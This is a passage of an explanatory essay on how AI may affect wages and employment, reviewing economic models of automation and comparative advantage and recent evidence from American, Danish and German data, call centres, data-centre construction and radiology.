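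It is harder to say how many people such services can employ. Many customers pay for them with wages from jobs that AI may take over. A preference for human workers also protects those workers only while customers can tell whether a person or AI is doing the work. A company could use AI to answer letters, or even to make phone calls, without anyone noticing.

### Why the last human tasks matter

Even a few tasks that only people can do may keep wages high. In *Automation, Partial and Full*, Growiec (2021) finds that automating some steps of a task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, but automating every step lowers demand for human work.

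In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb study work in which the quality of the result depends on every task. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a product requires two tasks, and its value is the quality of one multiplied by the quality of the other. A worker who divides the day between them achieves a quality of 0.5 in each, so the product is worth 0.25. If a machine takes over one task, also at a quality of 0.5, the worker can spend all day on the other and raise its quality to 1, which doubles the product's value to 0.5.

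A machine that did both tasks at a quality of 0.5 would bring the value back down to 0.25, so the company would keep the worker. But if the machine reaches a quality of 1 in both, the worker adds nothing. The number of a person's tasks that AI can do is therefore a poor guide to whether they will lose their job, because AI can raise the worker's value by doing the first task and then eliminate it by also doing the second.

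The effects of automation may also come late. People often do a simple task partly because it makes them better at a harder one. A lawyer who reads the documents probably gives better advice. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, shows that automating the first few tasks in such a group may barely change output, because people keep doing some of them for practice. Once AI can also do the group's other automatable tasks, it becomes worthwhile to hand them all over. So a small effect of AI on an occupation to date is only weak evidence that the effect will stay small.

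Jones and Tonetti apply the same idea to the whole economy. They describe tasks as "weak links" because a shortage of any one of them limits total output. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of the economy, output would grow by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.3. In the earlier example, σ was 3 and measured how easily AI can replace a worker. Both values can be right at the same time, because a company may need every task done but not care whether a worker or AI does it.

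Cognitive work is, by their estimate, a third of the economy. By this formula, doing all of it for free would raise output by less than 20 percent, because everything else would still take as long as before. If σ were 0.75 instead of 0.3, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on how essential each task is.

If humans always have to do 5 percent of tasks, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would raise output about 3.6 times. Almost all income would go to workers, because their tasks would be the only scarce ones. If machines eventually do everything, all income would go to the owners of the machines. In a simulation based on historical trends in American business, these two futures look the same for the next 75 years. Economic growth may therefore be a very poor guide to which one is coming.

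That simulation relies on estimates from ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti asked it how many tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic". By their count, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines in the whole economy improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10 percent a year by 2040.

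### When wages start to fall

Wages can collapse before AI can do everything. In Korinek and Suh's model, automation makes workers more valuable at first because they can concentrate on the tasks that machines cannot do. But each newly automated task pushes people into the tasks that remain. When there are too few of those to occupy everyone, some people have to do work that machines can also do, and they can earn no more than it would cost to have a machine do it.

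That happens once the automated share of tasks reaches K / (K + L), where K is the amount of work machines can do and L is the amount people can do. If machines can do ten times as much as people, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. When tasks strongly complement each other, the wage in their example rises to almost seven times its starting level when 83 percent of tasks are automated. It then falls by about 85 percent before automation reaches 91 percent, even though people are still needed for 9 percent of tasks.

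More machines raise the threshold, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulate several versions:

| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| AI automates a steady share of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| AI can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AI can do everything after five years | Collapse after about three years |
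| AI automates many tasks quickly, but a long tail of hard ones remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year nine |

In the last scenario, people who point to new jobs around AI could be right in the end, but only after years of low wages. German factory workers who lost their jobs in 2012 could not wait for the next solar boom, and many people with mortgages would not manage nine years of low wages either.

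A shortage of something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this case, wages peak after about ten years even though some tasks always need people. Automating research improves the outlook, because new technology makes all workers more productive, including those who compete with machines.

According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), total labour income disappears if the number of tasks that need people falls faster than the remaining ones gain value. For example, if the number of human tasks falls by 10 percent a year and the pay for each grows by 8 percent, total pay falls by about 3 percent a year.

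These models are better at showing what could happen than when. Nobody knows how much of the work in the economy will prove too hard for AI, and the simulations rely on an assumed amount.

### Comparative advantage

A common reply is that people will always have work, even if AI is better at everything, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo developed this idea in the early 19th century to explain why a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that makes every product more efficiently.

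Suppose AI can write 20 reports or answer 40 customer calls with an hour of computing, while a person can write one report or answer ten calls in an hour. AI is better at both, but it gives up only two calls for each report it writes, while the person gives up ten. It is therefore best for the person to answer calls and leave the reports to AI. As long as computing power is scarce, it is worth paying a person to free some of it for better uses.

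Comparative advantage does not guarantee a good wage. A person who answers ten calls an hour saves a company a quarter of an hour of computing. If computing costs 80 euros an hour, the company will pay that person at most 20 euros an hour. If the price of computing falls to 20 euros, the most it will pay falls to 5 euros. The person still has a comparative advantage in answering calls, but might not be able to live on the wage. A minimum wage above 5 euros would then leave the person unemployed, and the cost of managing an employee could do the same.

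The worked example with σ = 3 gives a similar result. For everyone to keep their job, wages have to fall by about 17 percent when the price of AI halves, and by a total of 57 percent after four halvings.

Comparative advantage also does not reserve the most important work for people. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which an economy needs in ever larger amounts to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not have to expand for the economy to grow. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. If some bottleneck work were left to people alone, it would hold back everything that AI produces. It therefore makes sense to use AI for that work too, even if people are relatively better at it. This is consistent with Ricardo's theory, in which a very large country that trades with a very small one may have to make both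 products itself.

In Restrepo's model, people can still work, but they can't earn more than the computing needed to replace them would cost. As computing power grows, workers' share of total income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations per second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers. Those computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, which would leave human work very valuable. But AI doesn't have to imitate a whole brain to draft a contract, so the limit on pay is probably much lower for many jobs.

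Restrepo is still fairly optimistic about total wages. A group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so they would stay in the AI economy only if it paid them at least as much. In the example of the customer calls, hourly pay falls from 20 euros to 5, but the price of a call falls from 2 euros to 50 cents, so an hour's pay still buys ten calls. Rent might not fall, however, and a zone without AI would need land and energy that AI companies also want. Restrepo acknowledges that the argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AI to help expand their supply.

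Restrepo's result differs from Korinek and Suh's wage collapse mainly in its starting point. Restrepo compares wages after full automation with those in an economy where computers do none of the work. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages collapse only from the peak that partial automation made possible, and they also end up no lower than before any automation. People today already benefit from decades of automation, so their wages could fall a long way without disproving Restrepo's result. His result also applies only to total wages. A particular group of workers still loses pay when AI learns the last task they can do.

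People could make up for lower wages by owning some of the computers, but most workers would have to buy their share with savings from their wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* shows that this source of savings disappears along with labour income. Restrepo therefore suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing what it earns.

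## What employment data show about AI so far

If AI follows the solar pattern, employment should fall where AI does people's work for them and grow where AI makes their work more valuable. American and European data contain signs of both, but most of the effects are small, and it is often hard to tell whether AI caused them.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. They averaged about 5,000 a month, but the monthly numbers vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counted a record 38,579 such cuts in May 2026, about 40 percent of all job cuts employers announced that month, and 1,265 in October.

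Job cuts attributed to AI fell 97 percent over the summer either because a few large companies happened to announce their cuts in May or because employers changed the reasons they gave, not because AI became less able to replace workers. A company that hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to attribute its layoffs to AI, because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake. Some companies also cut jobs to pay for AI, without having any AI that can do the work. Andy Challenger of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas has said that the money for these roles is going to AI, whether or not AI is replacing the roles.

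The count also misses many lost jobs, because a company that stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave has no layoffs to announce. The number of jobs that AI has eliminated could therefore be higher or lower than 208,000.

Goldman Sachs used a model to estimate that AI's net effect was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in affected American industries as of June 2026. A separate analysis by the bank finds that AI slowed American job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The bank thinks the true effect was probably smaller, because the second estimate doesn't fully include hiring to build data centres. That estimate also depends on scores for how easily AI can replace or assist people in each job, which are partly a matter of judgment.

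### Call centres

Call centres are a better place to look for substitution, because AI chatbots already answer routine questions. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, an October 2026 analysis by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, finds that worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the 70 quarters since 2009, employment has been lower than a year earlier only in the most recent eight.

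Revelio Labs compares employment in call centres with employment in other office and administrative work in middle-income countries. The two grew together until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Since then, call-centre employment has stalled or shrunk while other white-collar employment has kept growing, so a general slump in office jobs can't explain the difference. There could be other causes, such as companies moving customers to apps and websites that involve little AI, but the timing and the type of work suggest that AI is at least part of the cause.

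The scale effect also seems likely to be small in customer service, because customers won't have many more complaints just because answering them becomes cheaper. Companies might offer more generous support, but they are mostly planning to save money. The call-centre operator TP wants to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost cuts.

The decline is slow compared with the German solar crash, in which more than half of the industry's jobs disappeared within two years. But people who leave call centres face some of the same problems as the German factory workers. Among those in middle-income countries who change jobs, only 10.8 percent move into technical support, software and similar roles, where median pay is 7 to 13 percent higher. Half end up in other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

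The Philippines seems to contradict this. Employment in its contact-centre and business-process industry rose 4 percent, or roughly 60,000 people, to 1.68 million, according to an industry association cited in *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its count includes back-office workers as well as call staff, so it isn't directly comparable with Revelio's.

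AI may nevertheless have helped the Philippines. Fortune (2026) cites research showing that an early AI translation feature on eBay raised international exports by 17.5 percent. The economist Emma Harrington thinks AI could similarly make it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. Revelio finds that the global decline began in high-income countries, which would fit such a shift. If work has shifted this way, some of the new jobs in Manila were previously done in places such as Ohio, much as Chinese panel factories took over production from German ones. Such growth lasts only while employers get better value from a Filipino agent using AI than from AI alone.

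### Young workers in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence of lost work comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025, updated August 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of American workers through June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could help with, then compares people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed 40 percent of occupations with people of the same age in the rest.

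Since November 2022, employment of these young workers has fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed occupations and grown by about 10 percent in the others, according to *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of the update. If the exposed occupations had grown at the same rate as the others, they would now have about 110 young workers for every 100 they had at the start. They have about 89, which is 19 percent fewer. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so anything that increased hiring in those occupations would also widen the gap.

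Several details suggest that AI is involved:

- The gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and has kept widening, although interest rates peaked well before then.
- Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to assist them, employment is flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers.
- Young workers lost ground in jobs that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that depend on practice.
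- The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology companies and computer occupations.

These data resemble the solar case, with AI as a substitute for some workers and a complement to others. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. It is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. When they allow for changes in each company's overall hiring, the estimates point in the same direction but vary more with the method.

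Job advertisements raise similar doubts. Economists at the New York Fed, quoted by the Miami Herald, found that vacancies in occupations exposed to AI were already falling behind before ChatGPT came out. A report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US found that in industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed in the wider economy (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

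The junior share of jobs can fall even when the number of junior jobs doesn't. If a company with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires 20 more senior ones, the junior share falls from 40 percent to 33 percent. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) find a similar pattern in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, which uses 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They treat companies as AI adopters if their advertisements involve generative AI, and compare these companies' foreign affiliates with similar affiliates elsewhere. The junior share fell at the adopters' affiliates, mainly because senior employment grew.

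In the American payroll data, by contrast, the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell. AI probably explains some of that decline, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Unemployment among new American graduates also rose, by 1.6 percentage points in three years, to 5.6 percent in early 2026, according to SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute.

### Danish companies that adopted AI

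Measures of exposure show only where companies could use AI. Denmark has data on actual use, which researchers can link to official records of each worker's pay and hours.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including software development, journalism and customer support. The study compares chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. By December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent.

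Humlum and Vestergaard also find that young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark, as it has in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged their staff to use chatbots did not contribute more to the decline than others. This counts against AI as the cause, but it isn't conclusive. A company can lose work to AI without adopting it, as a translation agency does when its customers start using chatbots themselves. Also, about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots on the job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the comparison group was using AI too.

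A newer working paper from Denmark's central bank, *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), does find an effect. It follows companies that first reported using AI in 2023. It estimates how fast each company was growing in 2021 and 2022, then measures how far the company later departed from that path, compared with companies in the same industry that reported no AI use. A company that had been growing by 3 percent a year and then stopped growing would be about 6 percent below its path two years later, even if it had dismissed no one.

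Employment at early adopters was about 6 percent below trend after two years, relative to non-adopters, and 11 percent below by late 2025. In the occupations most exposed to AI, it was about 25 percent below trend, compared with 7 percent in other occupations. Companies adjusted by hiring less, and wages did not change. The overall decline occurred entirely at companies with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Larger adopters shifted employment towards less exposed occupations but kept their total headcount on trend.

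The different dates of the two Danish studies don't fully explain their different results, because the gap in the central bank's data had already opened by the end of 2024. The studies also define adopters differently, and Bonin and colleagues have a cleaner comparison group and almost a year more data. But a company that planned to hire less might have adopted AI as part of the same plan. Bonin and colleagues acknowledge this and don't describe their result as causal. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable, which makes it less likely that AI was already doing the work of everyone they didn't hire.

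Denmark's overall employment shows no clear effect of AI. Signe Krogstrup, a governor of Denmark's central bank, takes this to mean that the people whom firms that adopted AI would have hired found jobs elsewhere (Xinhua, *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI*, 2026). This is plausible while jobs are plentiful, as they were during Germany's solar boom, when most of the people hired would have had work anyway.

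### German workers

German studies cover earlier kinds of AI. *AI, Task Changes in Jobs, and Worker Reallocation* (Gathmann, Grimm and Winkler, 2024) measures each industry's exposure by counting the AI patents up to 2018 that the industry could use. It combines this measure with social security records and surveys of what people do at work. It then compares similar workers in the same occupation as their industries became more exposed.

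AI reduced the time people spent gathering and investigating information and increased the time they spent monitoring processes. It destroyed few jobs, but workers in exposed industries were more likely to change employers. About half of those who moved stayed in the same narrowly defined industry, and the rest went to similar industries with less exposure to AI. Many laid-off solar workers could not move to another employer in their own industry. In industries exposed to AI, low-skilled workers lost some pay whether or not they moved, while high-skilled workers who stayed in their jobs earned more.

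*AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) studies demand for AI skills, which should include demand for much of the work of putting AI to use. It uses German job advertisements from 2017 to 2023 and official records for 2 percent of the working population to track what happens to workers when a larger share of the advertisements for their occupation and region lists AI skills. A regional boom might raise demand for AI skills and for other workers at the same time, so the study predicts local demand for AI skills from national trends.

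On average, more demand for AI skills had no clear effect on earnings or time in work. But doubling the share of AI vacancies raised the earnings of experts, the workers in the most complex jobs, by 0.65 percent, or about 403 euros a year. Other workers lost up to 0.3 percent. The differences between income groups were larger. The lowest-paid tenth of workers lost eight days of work a year and 3.9 percent of their earnings, while some better-paid groups gained up to five days and 2.5 percent. Storm and colleagues call this last result only suggestive.

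Demand for AI skills mainly benefited people who were already doing well. A doubling in vacancies that ask for AI skills is also a small increase in absolute terms, because few asked for them to begin with. Only 13 percent of German companies used AI in 2023, up from 6 percent in 2019.

There is less evidence on Germany for the period since then. Goldman reported in August 2026 that job growth has slowed more in industries that AI could automate, most clearly in Germany, Australia and the United States, according to the Korean news site Newsway (2026). The slowdown began in the second half of 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that year, so something else must have started it.

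### The data-centre boom

The largest visible gain in jobs is in construction. Goldman estimates that since 2022, American employment in the construction trades that build data centres has grown by 319,000 more than expected from the trend in construction. Its estimate six months earlier was 212,000. These jobs are for electricians, ventilation specialists and builders, which makes them the closest counterpart to the German installation boom. In November 2026, specialist contractors for commercial and other non-residential buildings added 8,800 jobs, while total American employment fell by 6,000.

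Lichtenberg warns against directly comparing the 208,000 layoffs with the 319,000 construction jobs. The difference between them doesn't show that AI has created more work than it has destroyed, because the layoff count leaves out people whom companies didn't hire, and the construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend, not a count of people. Some of the electricians would also have had work on other buildings, and few of the marketing and customer-service workers who lose their jobs have the skills to wire a data centre.

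AI almost certainly caused this boom. Companies worldwide will spend more than a trillion dollars on AI-related investment in 2026. It is less clear that cheap AI caused it. German installers had work as long as customers wanted panels, even if panel makers earned nothing. Data-centre builders depend on AI and cloud companies that expect to earn a return. If a price war ruined those companies' margins, they might stop building even while more people than ever used AI. The builders are in a similar position to Centrotherm, which did well selling machines to panel factories until its customers got into trouble.

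Cheaper AI could still support construction if people used so much more of it that more computers were needed. But as with German installers, the amount of work depends on how much capacity companies add each year. If they added data centres at half the current rate, at least half of the additional construction jobs would disappear.

The American Edge Project, cited by Fortune (2026), expects the data centre boom to generate about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only 697,000 permanent jobs in operations. Politics could also end the boom. In November 2026, voters voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

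### Radiologists

Radiologists could be a more lasting example of complementary labour, because their work does not end when a building is finished. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. The number of American radiologists has instead grown, as Slok points out, even though AI has entered the field. American regulators have now approved more than 500 AI imaging products, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*.

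Radiology AI products find possible tumours, measure organs and help to draft reports. A radiologist also checks the scan against the patient's history, decides how urgent the case is, talks to other doctors and signs the report. Because radiologists do all of this, they benefit from faster readings, much as installers benefit from cheaper panels.

But an ageing population may explain more of the additional jobs than AI does. Some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month. Gonzalez, in *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce*, also reports rising use of imaging and growing workloads. To show that AI contributed, researchers would have to check whether hospitals that introduced it ordered more scans or hired more radiologists than similar hospitals that did not.

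The headcount is also a poor measure of demand when radiologists are scarce. Training one takes many years, so a sudden rise in demand raises pay and lengthens waits before it increases the number of radiologists. AI could have reduced the number of radiologists that hospitals want without anyone noticing, because there were too few to start with. Still, the case of radiology shows that a machine can get good at a profession's best-known task without putting its members out of work, at least for ten years.

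### New work inside old jobs

Much of the work of "installing" AI may not appear as new jobs, because existing employees do it. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, about 8 percent of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots where employers did nothing to promote the tools, and about 17 percent had where employers promoted them. Some of these users now check AI's output, write rules for using it or fit it into the company's procedures, which makes them the counterparts of solar installers.

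Of the users who saved time, 85 percent spent it on other tasks, which helps explain how AI could change people's work without changing their hours. Job counts may therefore miss some of the complementary work, since a customer-service agent who spends Fridays correcting a chatbot is still counted as a customer-service agent.

AI may also have helped some people into better jobs. Chatbot users were more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. They were too few to raise average earnings, and they may also have been more ambitious and would have moved up anyway.

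### How small totals hide large shifts

An average effect of zero can mean that nothing happened or that gains and losses cancelled out. In Storm and colleagues' study, experts make up 16 percent of full-time workers. If they gain 0.65 percent and everyone else loses about 0.12 percent, the average change is zero, even though five out of six workers are worse off.

A large effect on a small group can also be hard to see in national totals. Suppose that small companies using AI employ 4 percent of a country's workers and their employment is 15 percent below trend. National employment is then at most 0.6 percent lower, and the difference disappears if the people they didn't hire find other jobs. Bonin and colleagues give this as the main reason Denmark's totals look normal. They also find that AI adoption explains only about a quarter of the weaker employment in AI-exposed industries. The rest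 comes from companies that were shrinking for other reasons, so the industry figures would exaggerate AI's effect.

American white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, but the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs, so total employment looks healthy. Irwin and Brown report 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. This estimate is much less certain, because the gap is 4.5 percent of the expected jobs and would disappear if white-collar growth after 2019 would have been about 0.6 percentage points a year slower even without AI. Irwin and Brown themselves mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible reasons for slower growth.

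### Why the effects may come late

Many companies have only just begun to use AI. About a quarter of American workplaces used it by late 2026, according to the Census Bureau figures that Goldman follows. In Denmark, the share of surveyed companies using AI rose from 15 percent in 2023 to 43 percent in 2025, so almost two thirds of the companies using it in 2025 had probably started after 2023. If the gap opens as slowly at these companies as it did at the early adopters, most of the effect has yet to appear.

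Waiting for more data will only partly solve the problem. Employment will have had more time to adjust, but it will be harder to say what would have happened without AI. Bonin and colleagues point out that by 2025 so many companies used AI that the remaining ones were no longer a credible comparison group.

AI has also changed faster than researchers can study it. The German patent data end in 2018, the German vacancy data in 2023, and Humlum and Vestergaard's records in December 2024. At that time, the best models could not reliably do software tasks that take a person an hour, while today's best models can complete some that take more than a day. Good evidence that chatbots had little effect in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of AI agents in 2026.

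Companies may also put off dismissals until a recession. Research by Goldman's Joseph Briggs, covered in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026), finds that they have tended to do so with earlier kinds of automation. In good times, a company can hire less and let its staff shrink as people leave. Goldman expects little hiring and few layoffs through 2027, with AI displacing more workers after that. The slower hiring in the Danish and American data fits the forecast through 2027 fairly well, but the later displacement can't be checked against employment figures until 2028.
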